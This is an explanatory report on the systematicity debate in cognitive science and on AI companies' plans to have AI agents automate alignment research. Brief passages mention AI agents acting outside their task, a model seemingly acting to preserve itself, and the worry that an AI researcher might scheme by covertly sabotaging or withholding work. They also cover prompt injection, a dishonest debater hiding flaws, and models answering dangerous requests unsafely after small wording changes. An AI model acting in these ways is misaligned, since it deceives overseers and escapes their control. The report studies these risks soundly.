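# The systematicity debate and whether AI can automate novel alignment research

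## The question, the plans and the ideas needed

The systematicity debate is a dispute in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind about whether neural networks can explain why thought is systematic. A mind is systematic when its ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think structural variants of it. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks of simple units do not explain why minds are systematic, and the debate has continued since.

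Today's AI systems descend from the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised, and some AI companies want those systems to take over a good part of alignment research, which is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and of finding out whether they do. The agent they have in mind is usually called an automated alignment researcher. It would propose, run and interpret alignment experiments with little human direction. Existing methods are not good enough, so some of its work would have to be new. The companies' plans therefore depend on how far networks can go beyond what they have learned, which has long been in doubt.

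### Networks, training and unfamiliar cases

A neural network is a computer program built from many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how much one unit's output counts for the next. Programmers start with random weights and run a training procedure that adjusts them. The procedure feeds the network an example, compares its output with the desired output, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a very large number of steps, the network gives good outputs for the examples and, if training goes well, for others like them. AI is "grown more than designed", as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki puts it in *An Alien Mind* (2026), and no description that people can fully understand captures its overall behaviour.

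A language model is a neural network first trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a stretch of text. A model that does this well can also write, by adding one predicted piece after another. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on problems where a correct solution earns a higher score. Many models now write out intermediate reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. To turn a model into an agent, developers wrap it in a harness, software that gives it memory, tools and a procedure without changing the model itself.

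A model's abilities depend heavily on the texts and problems it was trained on. A model trained on plenty of computer code and almost no Faroese will program better than it writes Faroese. Training does more than store text, though. Many of the sentences people type into a language model have never occurred before, word for word, and the model can still handle them because they resemble what it learned from. The hard question is how much a new task can differ from the training material before the model fails.

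Researchers call a case out-of-distribution when it differs in kind from the cases a model trained on. For example, someone who learns to drive during a dry summer can handle a new bend in the next town because it is the same sort of bend she practised on. But on the first icy morning, she turns the wheel as usual and the car goes straight on. Ice would have been familiar if her lessons had included an afternoon on a skid pan. Whether a case is out-of-distribution therefore depends on what the training contained and which differences one counts, and anyone who tests a model on such cases has to state both. When a model has trained on a large share of all public text, it can be hard to tell what the training left out.

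Much of alignment research is also about generalisation to unfamiliar cases. Pachocki calls this the fundamental challenge of the field, because as models become more capable, people use them in settings less like their training, where the values they learned may not carry over. His example is a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents followed a rule against tricking people, but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of what they had been trained to do in other settings. An automated alignment researcher would therefore have to study other models' failures to generalise while also generalising well itself.

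### Three kinds of alignment research

The jobs that make up alignment research differ a good deal in how anyone could tell that they had gone well.

Some alignment research consists of fixing failures that researchers can already measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner list ten in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They include sycophancy, where a model gives up a correct answer because the user believes something else, and prompt injection, where it follows an instruction that someone has hidden in the material it is processing. Many such failures have public benchmarks, which are sets of test cases with a rule for scoring them. Researchers propose a change to the training, run it, and check the score. They also need to test whether the improvement generalises, using a held-out test kept from the system during training and tuning, and to make sure that the fix has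 not damaged the model's general abilities. This process is slow, and Chen and colleagues think human time is the bottleneck.

Another job is to devise new methods and concepts. Pachocki gives two past examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its further training, and chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. A more recent example comes from Google DeepMind's research on debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. A dishonest debater can break an easy problem into many hard subproblems, so that its opponent cannot tell which one contains the flaw. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes a remedy in which the opponent attaches probabilities to the claims instead of having to identify the faulty one.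 The dishonest debater must then say which probability is unreasonable, which its own obfuscation prevents it from doing. To make this change, researchers had to see what was wrong with the old rules and think of new ones, which they would not have learned to do from a benchmark score.

Alignment research also involves judging what a body of evidence shows about a model's safety. Developers may set out this judgement as a safety case, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. The hard part is interpreting the evidence. In one investigation that Shah and Farquhar mention, a model seemed to be acting to preserve itself, but the cause turned out to be ambiguous instructions. Counting the incidents would not have distinguished between the two explanations.

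These jobs can be sorted into crisp and fuzzy tasks. A task is crisp if it has clear criteria for success that experts agree on, and fuzzy if it doesn't. A fuzzy task is also hard to supervise if people judge the results with a systematic bias, since adding reviewers who share that bias would not help. Fixing a measured failure is close to crisp, while judging a safety case is fuzzy and may well be hard to supervise. Work on new methods can be either crisp or fuzzy. A training technique may have a numerical measure of success, but a new account of what counts as deception in a machine has none.

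The boundaries are not sharp. A benchmark for deception relies on someone's idea of what deception is, and someone has to weigh a high score on it as evidence. An agent that only fixes measured failures still depends on people or other agents for the rest of the work.

### The plans

In 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed the best-known early version of the idea, under the name superalignment. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) quotes OpenAI's question of how to ensure that "AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intentions". People cannot easily supervise work they cannot follow, and OpenAI's strategy was to automate the research itself. The idea outlasted the company's superalignment team, which was disbanded. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) lists a press report on the disbanding and another, from May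 2024, on the move of Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety work, to its rival Anthropic.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* examines the question at length. He also gave a talk on it at Anthropic in April 2025. He worries that if AI labour comes to drive progress in AI capabilities while safety work still depends on scarce and slow human researchers, the humans will probably run out of time. He therefore sets an intermediate goal of building what he calls, after Leike, an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does all the cognitive work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If humans could build the superintelligence alone, they could also build the MVP and then have its help, and they might be able to build the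 MVP even if they could not build the superintelligence alone.

Carlsmith separates this goal from "hand-off", when humans no longer play any meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good. Humans can still review an MVP's work. He also warns that the AI may scheme, meaning that it covertly sabotages or withholds research to gain power. People may be unable to evaluate what the AI produces, a danger he thinks is greatest for research that cannot be checked by experiment or formal proof. The AI may also have too little to learn from, since alignment is a young field with few good examples and few experts to give feedback. This last worry is the most relevant to the systematicity debate, because scarce examples matter most to a learner that cannot generalize far beyond them.

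As of late 2026, the three leading Western laboratories have taken different positions, and OpenAI's is the most explicit. On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that such a system could also do alignment research. Pachocki wrote the same day that the company's top priority was to build this researcher, iterate with it on the alignment problem, and find ways for people to stay involved.

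OpenAI reports that in mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. But very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI also concedes that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human help. Fortune (2026) reported that some people hope this process will yield novel alignment strategies, while many safety experts fear the process.

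*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), released in April by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports trials in which agents built on Claude far outdid two human researchers on one problem with a single numerical score. The agents were looking for better ways for a weak model to teach a stronger one, which stands in for humans supervising AI smarter than themselves. Anthropic warned that the result did not make the agents general-purpose alignment scientists, since it had picked a problem unusually well suited to automation, and it called human oversight essential. As a bootstrapping step in its longer plan, if the agents found a method that worked across many domains, Anthropic could use it to train automated researchers to assess fuzzier work. Chen and colleagues, who worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme, propose a more modest division of labour, in which people choose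 or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has higher expectations for AI research in general. In May 2026 he gave a 60% probability to AI research and development with no humans involved by the end of 2028 (Lermen, 2026).

Google DeepMind treats automation as an aid to safety research. In 2025 Shah and colleagues wrote that AI might have to take on more safety tasks if progress accelerated. Their approach was not primarily aimed at building an AI system that could do safety research, but they said it could be specialised for that purpose. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the company contrasted this with OpenAI's strategy and said automation should support the work without becoming its central goal. The company's safety team still points to the 2025 document, and Farquhar and Shah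 (2026) write in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that its outline has not changed much.

Google DeepMind's practice has still changed somewhat. Shah and Farquhar report an automated system for auditing models and more effort on aligning current Gemini models, partly in case near-future versions drive AI research directly. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside directory entry, lists "automated alignment research" beside the name of an engineering group there. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, named recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its recent progress. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also said humans would keep oversight of the process.

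None of these companies says that agents have fully replaced people. The handover to agents is a matter of degree, and the open question is which jobs they can do well enough, and with what kind of checking.

### Two arguments

A sceptic can argue against the handover in four steps:

1. Neural networks lack systematicity.
2. So they generalise poorly beyond their training.
3. Novel research lies beyond the training data.
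4. So nobody should trust AI with novel alignment research.

An optimist can answer with a chain of the same length:

1. Research is mostly recombination: it makes new things by joining existing ideas, each used essentially as it was.
2. Networks now recombine well.
3. So most research, alignment research included, is within their reach.
4. So the handover can work.

No single author seems to argue either chain in full. This report pieces both together from the philosophy of mind, experiments on how networks generalise, studies of scientific novelty, and writing on AI safety. The links between the steps therefore need as much scrutiny as the steps themselves.

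Sceptics infer from the systematicity argument that neural networks will generalise poorly, but this inference is weaker than it looks. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for an explanation of why minds recombine thoughts as they do. A network might recombine very well in practice even though nothing in its design guarantees it. Good performance would then undermine the claim about generalisation without answering Fodor and Pylyshyn's philosophical objection. The lack of a guarantee would also be a practical worry, because the network could still fail where nobody predicted it would.

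The phrase "beyond the training data" is also ambiguous, because it covers both new combinations and inventions. A method that joins two familiar techniques is missing from the data only as a combination. To produce it, a model needs compositional generalisation, the ability to correctly handle new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. Invention requires more, because an invention has at least one structural part that did not exist before. Sceptics have to show either that networks fail even at combination or that alignment needs invention, while optimists have to show that alignment mostly does not need invention. How much of each the field needs is unknown. Past successes are an unreliable guide, since the remaining problems may be unsolved because combining existing ideas was not enough.

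Carlsmith offers a reason to doubt that lack of ability will remain the obstacle. He expects that AI capable of escaping human control could also do alignment research as well as top experts. If so, networks too limited to do the research, as the sceptic claims they are, would also be too limited to make it urgent. But a system could be dangerous because of skills that its training covered thoroughly, such as breaking into computers, and still be poor at forming new concepts about alignment.

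The most important word is "trust", and trust does not follow directly from ability. An agent that generalises badly can still be useful where tests easily weed out its bad ideas. Anthropic therefore suggests that producing many ideas might make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are likely to work, and that evaluation would then become the bottleneck. An agent that generalises superbly still deserves no trust if it is scheming. In judging a safety case, there may be no easy test for either fault. Pachocki admits that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalisation and thinks one is unlikely to come soon without the help of more powerful AI. People would need something like that theory to know in advance how far to rely on an automated researcher's answers to unfamiliar questions, but they hope the researcher will help them find it. In the meantime, they can only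 try it on questions whose answers they can check, and then decide how far success there justifies relying on it for other questions.

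## Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument and what it predicts

When a person succeeds at one task, it is often easy to tell what else we can rely on them to do. A teacher who has heard a pupil say "John loves Mary" doesn't bother to test "Mary loves John". In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn asked what a mind must be like for the teacher's assumption to be safe. They concluded that minds work on structured symbols. Connectionism tries to explain cognition without such symbols, using networks of simple weighted units.

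### Symbols and nodes

Both sides accept that thinking involves representations, which are inner states that stand for things in the world. They disagree about whether those representations have parts. A classical architecture applies rules to structured symbols, whose parts stay intact inside the whole. Fodor and Pylyshyn describe a machine that writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q ("P and Q") appears on its tape. The expression "A&B" literally contains an "A", and one rule covers every expression of that form, however long P and Q are.

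A small network can draw the same inference. One node stands for A&B, another stands for A, and a link lets activity in the A&B node excite the A node. But the A&B node does not contain the A node, since the two are only wired together. The label "A&B" has parts, but it is there for the human reader, and relabelling every node would not change how the network runs. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that spreading each representation over many units, as connectionists often do, doesn't help. The representation then has many pieces, but the pieces need not mean anything on their own.

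### Productivity, systematicity and inference

The oldest argument for structured symbols starts from productivity, which is people's ability, in principle, to understand an unlimited number of sentences with a finite brain. Rules that build long expressions out of shorter ones would explain this ability. A network is less suited to explaining it, because adding memory means adding units, which changes the network's connections and so changes the machine, whereas a computer can be given more memory and keep its program. But connectionists could deny that people have this unlimited ability. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading connectionists, pointed out that people fail on sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed such failures to limited memory, but they were willing to leave the question open because they had another argument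 with a weaker premise.

That premise is that related abilities come together. A tourist who has memorised a phrase book may know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because they learned each phrase separately. Native speakers' knowledge of vocabulary is also piecemeal, since knowing the word "cat" does not help anyone with "deciduous conifer", but their knowledge of grammar never is. A "punctate" mind would be piecemeal throughout, able to think a thought but not its variants. Fodor and Pylyshyn claim that no such minds exist. They were prepared to bet that this holds for most animals too, so that an animal that can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle can also learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square.

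Structured symbols would explain the pattern. If the thought that John loves Mary consists of symbols for John, Mary and loving, arranged in a certain order, then a mind that has this thought already has all the parts of the thought that Mary loves John. The explanation also assumes that each symbol contributes roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs. Idioms are the exception, since someone who knows "kicked" and "bucket" still has to learn what "kicked the bucket" means.

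Reasoning is systematic in the same way. Someone who infers "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store" will also infer it from a longer list of people. The tape machine draws both inferences with one rule. In the network, each premise has its own node, so a designer could just as easily build a mind that draws the inference from lists of three or five people but not four. Fodor and Pylyshyn also imagine a mind that draws the inference only from premises it acquired on a Tuesday.

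### Exhibiting and explaining

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) reduce the argument to a language with four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. For example, a could be John, b Mary and R "loves". Suppose every speaker knows exactly these four sentences. A lookup table with four entries would reproduce their behaviour perfectly, and it is probably the most efficient way to store such a small language. But it would not explain why every speaker knows all four, because a table could just as easily have three entries. A grammar with two names, one relation and the rule "name, relation, name" generates exactly these four sentences, so it explains why a speaker who knows one of them knows them all.

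The lookup table exhibits systematicity without explaining it, and Fodor and Pylyshyn think the same is true of connectionism. On connectionist principles, any collection of connected nodes is a possible mind. A connectionist could postulate that all real brains with an aRb node happen to have a bRa node too, but she would still have to say what mechanism makes nature produce only such brains. The only mechanism Fodor and Pylyshyn knew of that would do this was a classical architecture.

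Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument allows for systematic networks. A network can carry out the operations of a symbol-processing computer, as leading connectionists agreed, and a network that does so will be as systematic as the computer. But in that case the symbols explain the systematicity, and the network only implements them, as circuits implement a program. *Systematicity redux* states the resulting dilemma: if connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it is not an adequate theory of the mind, and if it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought (an inner system of symbols), it is not an alternative to the symbolic theory.

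Fodor and Pylyshyn left connectionists one modest option, which was to claim that networks account for only part of the mind. They guessed that this part would be statistical inference. At the end of the paper, they contrast it with learning as theory construction, which proceeds by "framing hypotheses and evaluating them against evidence". This is the closest they come to saying whether networks could do research, but it is an opinion about learning that does not follow from their argument about systematicity.

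### Smolensky's tensor products

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky tried to give networks structured representations without turning them into symbol processors. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* distinguishes roles, such as lover and beloved, from fillers, such as John and Mary. Each role and each filler is a vector, a list of numbers that describes a pattern of activity over some units. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, an operation called the tensor product. It then adds the bindings together to represent the whole thought.

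Two-dimensional vectors are enough to show how it works, if one leaves out the verb. Let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1), and let the lover role be (1, 0) and the beloved role (0, 1). Each binding then occupies four units:

- John as lover is (1×1, 1×0, 2×1, 2×0) = (1, 0, 2, 0).
- Mary as beloved is (3×0, 3×1, 1×0, 1×1) = (0, 3, 0, 1).
- "John loves Mary" is their sum, (1, 3, 2, 1).
- Mary as lover is (3, 0, 1, 0) and John as beloved is (0, 1, 0, 2), so "Mary loves John" is (3, 1, 1, 2).

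Adding John's numbers to Mary's would give (4, 3) for both thoughts, so the sum wouldn't show who loves whom. The tensor products differ between the two thoughts, and the network can recover the parts from them. To find the lover in "John loves Mary", it multiplies the first pair of units by the lover role's numbers and adds the results, which gives 1×1 + 3×0 = 1. The second pair gives 2×1 + 1×0 = 2. The answer is (1, 2), which is John.

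With these simple roles, the lover and the beloved still occupy separate units, but the method also works when the roles share units. If the lover role is (0.6, 0.8) and the beloved role is (0.8, −0.6), "John loves Mary" becomes (3, −1, 2, 1), and no unit belongs to John or Mary alone. The same procedure gives John's vector, (1, 2), since 3×0.6 − 1×0.8 = 1 and 2×0.6 + 1×0.8 = 2. The recovery is exact because the two role vectors are at right angles and have length one.

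The tensor scheme answers one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaints from 1988. They had criticised a scheme by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in which John-as-lover and John-as-beloved were separate basic features with nothing in common. A mind built that way could easily have one without the other. In the tensor scheme, both contain the same vector for John. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed to many connectionist attempts to represent structure and concluded that structured representation could not be the main point of disagreement.

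Smolensky's scheme shows that networks can have structure, but it is less clear whether it explains why minds are systematic. A designer chose the vectors and the multiplication, and a network without them would still be a network. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, Smolensky accepted that systematicity is essentially automatic with symbols but takes considerable ingenuity to get from a network. A classicist can also say that a network that tracks roles and fillers is a symbol system, which brings back the dilemma.

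### Do symbols guarantee systematicity?

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that the symbolic theory doesn't meet the demand for a guarantee either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) retells his example. A machine has separate symbols for John, Mary, Jane and several relations, but its program lets it write "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John". Its sentences have parts that determine what they mean, yet it still has one thought without the other. Structured symbols therefore don't yield systematicity unless the rules also treat all the names alike.

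Aizawa compared such additions to a device in ancient astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, accounted for this by tying the motion of both planets to the Sun's, but his basic theory would have allowed them to move independently. In Copernicus's system, both planets circle the Sun inside the Earth's orbit, so they can never appear opposite it. Aizawa argued that classicists and connectionists are both in Ptolemy's position, because their basic theories also need an addition to account for systematicity.

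Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge cases like Aizawa's and defend a weaker claim, that symbols are systematic "by default". A grammar that rules out bRa needs an extra clause about which names may come first, and somebody has to justify that clause. This seems right, but it replaces a guarantee with a judgement about which theory is simpler. Fodor and a later co-author, Brian McLaughlin, had set a stricter standard, that systematicity should follow as a matter of natural law. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz doubts that classical architectures can meet that standard either. Queloz (2025) also points out in *Explainability Through Systematicity* that Fodor thought a punctate mind was conceivable but happened not to exist.

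Eponon and colleagues apply the comparison with Ptolemy to current AI. They regard chain-of-thought prompting and training on human feedback as similar patches on a design that doesn't require systematicity, and they think that neither scale nor refinement will fix the failures. The comparison may be a fair criticism of the explanation, but it doesn't support a forecast of failure, because astronomers used Ptolemy's system to predict the positions of planets for more than a thousand years.

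### Learning, and human lapses

Another reply explains systematicity by how a mind develops. Queloz draws on the philosopher Gareth Evans, who agreed that thoughts have structure but denied that this requires inner symbols. On Evans's view, someone who thinks that John is happy and that Harry is happy exercises the same ability twice. Thought would then be systematic because of how people acquire such abilities and reuse them in new cases. To satisfy Fodor and Pylyshyn, a defender of this view would still have to explain why the abilities carry over.

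Large networks may help answer this, because researchers can see which kinds of training make abilities carry over. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that networks can acquire compositionality from enough data and suitable practice. Much of the data is language and program code, which are symbolic systems, so a network that predicts them well has presumably picked up some of their structure. But Griffiths and colleagues concede that networks trained on perfectly systematic data have still failed to generalise systematically. Scale has helped, and so has meta-learning, which trains a network on many related tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni said in 2023 that a small network trained this way met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but Goodale and Mascarenhas deny that it did.

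If a network becomes systematic by learning, its systematicity depends on its training as well as its architecture. Classicists will object that the same architecture could have become punctate if trained on other examples. They are right, so the architecture alone does not explain the network's systematicity. But that is no reason to expect a network trained on ordinary language to be punctate.

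Other critics hold that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn suppose. For example, Griffiths and colleagues note that world knowledge interferes with judgements of logical validity in both people and language models. Classicists answer by distinguishing an ability from its use on a particular occasion. Goodale and Mascarenhas remark that an unpleasant experience with someone named Bill might affect how a person handles a sentence about Bill, but this would not show a gap in her grammar. Fodor and Pylyshyn add that people often do better with more time, or with pencil and paper.

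This defence is reasonable, but connectionists can use it too. Griffiths and colleagues report that changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone can lead a language model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request. It is hard to tell whether the model lacks an ability in such cases or has it and fails to use it, but the result is the same for the person relying on the model.

### A systematic body of thought

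Someone could be able to think every variant of every thought and still hold a jumble of opinions. Queloz therefore distinguishes microsystematicity, the recombinable structure inside a single thought, from macrosystematicity, the order among many thoughts. He takes the wider idea from eighteenth-century philosophers such as Immanuel Kant and gives it five dimensions:

- Consistency: the thoughts do not contradict one another.
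- Coherence: they support one another rationally.
- Comprehensiveness: they leave no gaps in what they are meant to cover.
- Principledness: particular claims fall under general principles.
- Parsimony: the principles are few.

A body of thought can have more or less of each, and gaining one may mean losing another, as when a theory covers an awkward case only by adding a principle. Nobody fully achieves this kind of order, so Queloz treats it as an ideal that guides thinking. To count as striving for it, an AI system would need a stable tendency to produce outputs that fit together and to correct those that do not, but it would not need desires or consciousness. Queloz calls the task of building such networks the "hard systematicity challenge".

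Theory-building research needs macrosystematicity more than most other work. An earlier draft, Queloz's *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, compares fundamental research with summarising a document. A reader can check a summary against the original, but fundamental research has no original to check against. Researchers are also looking for general principles that apply to many particular cases, so an AI system is under more pressure to trace its results back to such principles. Researchers also judge a new claim partly by how well it fits with what they already accept.

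For example, an AI system might propose a definition of deception in machines. Researchers would ask whether the definition covers a model that misleads people with true statements, and whether it wrongly covers a model that is merely mistaken. They would also want it to classify cases using a few principles instead of a growing list of exceptions. The definition could fail all these tests even if every sentence of the proposal were a correct new combination of familiar words.

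The 1988 argument doesn't settle whether networks can build theories of this kind. A classical machine that recombines its symbols flawlessly can store two contradictory axioms, so a symbolic design would not be enough to produce a good theory. A network that passes every test of recombination may also be bad at building theories.

### From explanation to performance

If the sceptic means by a lack of systematicity what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant, poor generalisation doesn't follow, because a missing explanation doesn't limit a network's performance. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves wrote that networks can realise virtually any mapping from inputs to outputs, though often only with a very large number of units.

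They did make one prediction closer to the sceptic's. If representations have no structure, they wrote, gaps in a mind's abilities should "proliferate arbitrarily". That would be sensible to expect of a network picked at random from all possible networks, but a trained network is not a random pick, and language models learn from text that is largely systematic. We therefore have to measure how many gaps a trained network has.

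Some gaps are easy to find. Queloz mentions that Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024, could identify Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The model could presumably represent both facts and failed to retrieve one, so it isn't quite a punctate mind. Still, nobody who had seen only the first answer would have expected the model to fail on the second question.

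The remaining point of the argument is that systematicity isn't guaranteed, which matters more as the number of combinations grows. A language with two names and one relation has four sentences, which are easy to test, but with a thousand names it has a million. If a grammar generates them, a tester can read the rules and see that they treat all names alike, or find the extra clause if the grammar is like Aizawa's machine. With a large network, she has to sample. If she draws 500 sentences at random and the network handles them all, she can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.6% of the million. This is excellent performance, but there could still be almost 6,000 failures, and she doesn't know which sentences they are. If users later favour a different mix of sentences, the 0.6% limit no longer applies to what they ask.

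Even guaranteed systematicity would only let a mind recombine concepts it already has. A mind that can think aRb can also think bRa because the two thoughts have the same parts, but this doesn't let it think about c if it has no symbol for c. Fodor held that no human or machine can learn a truly basic concept, so sceptics who think that people can invent and networks cannot will need a different argument.

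## Tests on artificial languages

To measure the gaps in a network's abilities, a tester has to know what it trained on, which is hard with a large language model. Researchers therefore invent tiny languages and train small networks only on these. Because they generate every training sentence, they know that any combination they leave out is new to the network.

Researchers also have to specify how new the test sentences are. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) sorts such tests by a scale from 1994. A network is weakly systematic if it can handle new combinations of familiar words, as long as each word appears in a position it had in training. For example, a network trained on "John loves Mary", "Mary loves Sue" and "Sue loves John" needs only weak systematicity to handle "Mary loves John", because the training sentences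 already include Mary as the lover and John as the beloved. If John had appeared only as the lover, the same sentence would require strong systematicity, which is closer to what people have.

### SCAN

The best-known of these languages is SCAN, in which each command stands for a sequence of actions. Lake and Baroni built it from 13 words that combine into 20,910 commands, and describe it in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). The command "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left twice, jump once and walk three times. The paper tested recurrent networks, which read a command word by word and were then the standard design for machine translation.

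When the networks trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the remaining commands right. Training on only 4% of the commands, or about 840, was enough for around 93%. But accuracy fell sharply when the test commands differed from the training commands in a systematic way. Networks trained on commands needing up to 22 actions got at most 20.8% right on commands needing between 24 and 48. The best of these networks reached only 60.2% when the experimenters forced it to produce the right number of actions.

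In the test closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, the training data included "jump" only on its own, but "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of command. Anyone who knows what "run twice" and "jump" mean also knows what "jump twice" means, but the best network got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right.

The networks could sometimes generalise from a command they had seen only on its own. When Lake and Baroni held out "turn left" in the same way, the best network scored 90.3%, probably because turning left is also part of other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had seen the action in many contexts. It had seen jumping only in answer to the bare word "jump". Adding longer "jump" commands to the training raised accuracy gradually, to 38.3% with 8 of them and 88.4% with 32, whereas a learner that had found the rule would not have needed so many.

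Even the successful networks had odd gaps. One that had learned "turn left" almost perfectly could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Such a network closely resembles the punctate mind that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought did not exist.

SCAN is now mainly of historical interest. Bastings and colleagues (2018) replied in *Jump to better conclusions* that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation, and Vegner and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that simple modelling tricks can produce good scores. According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), many methods now score almost perfectly, but they rely either on extra training data or on special designs that nobody has shown to work at scale beyond such tests.

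### Meta-learning for compositionality

Lake and Baroni later found a way to get much better results from an ordinary network by changing how it trained. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They gave it practice in learning new languages from a few examples, a procedure they call meta-learning for compositionality. It works as follows:

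1. A program makes up a small language. Four nonsense words each stand for a colour, and three others are function words, which repeat or rearrange the colours of the words around them.
2. The program writes 14 study examples, each of which pairs a string of words with a row of coloured discs. It also writes some queries, which are strings without an answer.
3. The network receives the study examples and one query as a single input, and produces a row of discs.
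4. The training procedure compares this row with the desired one and adjusts the weights.
5. The program moves on to another language, in which the same words mean different things. Remembering the old meanings is therefore no help.

The network trained on 100,000 such languages, going through the full set many times. After that, its weights stayed fixed, and it had to infer the rules of any new language from the study examples alone. The test language had rules like those in the following table, which shows eight of its 14 study examples.

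| Words | Discs |
|---|---|
| dax | yellow |
| fep | red |
| blicket | pink |
| gazzer | green |
| fep zup dax | red, yellow, red |
| dax wif | yellow, yellow, yellow |
| blicket kiki fep | red, pink |
| blicket kiki fep wif | red, red, red, pink |

Here "wif" triples the colour before it, "zup" puts the second colour between two copies of the first, and "kiki" swaps what is on either side of it. "Gazzer" is the held-out word, since it appears in the study examples only on its own. One query is "fep kiki gazzer wif". "Gazzer wif" gives three green discs, and "kiki" puts them before the red disc for "fep", so the answer is green, green, green, red.

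Lake and Baroni gave the same task to 25 people, who had no practice on other languages of this kind. They answered correctly 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the correct answer was longer than any they had studied. The best of ten trained networks got every query right, and Lake and Baroni report an average of 92.9% across all ten. An ordinary network trained only on the 14 study examples got none right.

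The best network also made mistakes about as often as people did when the researchers sampled from its possible answers instead of taking the most probable one. This resemblance is less impressive because the network was trained to make mistakes. In a fifth of the training cases, the desired answer was a mistake of a kind people make, and Lake and Baroni chose that proportion to match the human error rate.

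The method also cut the error rate on SCAN's held-out verb from 99.27% to 0.22%. But the network still got all of SCAN's longer commands wrong. It also failed completely on three types of new sentence structure in COGS, a test of translating English sentences into logical form. Lake and Baroni attribute these failures to a lack of productivity, which they treat as largely separate from systematicity.

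They claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge only for new languages that resemble those the network practised on, though a new language may contain unfamiliar strings. Meta-learning alone would not let a standard network handle a language that was itself out-of-distribution.

### Goodale and Mascarenhas's three levels of failure

Goodale and Mascarenhas retested a network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers, released, and described as perfectly systematic. They sorted its failures into three levels.

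At the first level, the network handles a string but fails on a close variant in the same language. Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the original study examples, generated 100 new queries at random, and ran each query under every possible assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 of the queries right under every assignment and 25 under none. Its success on the other 24 varied with the assignment.

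Changing one word can turn a success into a failure, as an example using the table's words shows. The original test included "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", which the network handled correctly. If "dax" replaces the first "gazzer", the answer should be three green discs followed by yellow, green, yellow. The network gave the equivalent answer under only 46% of the assignments. Under another 24%, its answer fitted a different grouping of the words, which a charitable marker might accept. Under the remaining 30%, its answer fitted no possible grouping, so ambiguity can't explain those failures, though similar ambiguities may explain some of the other failures in the set of 100.

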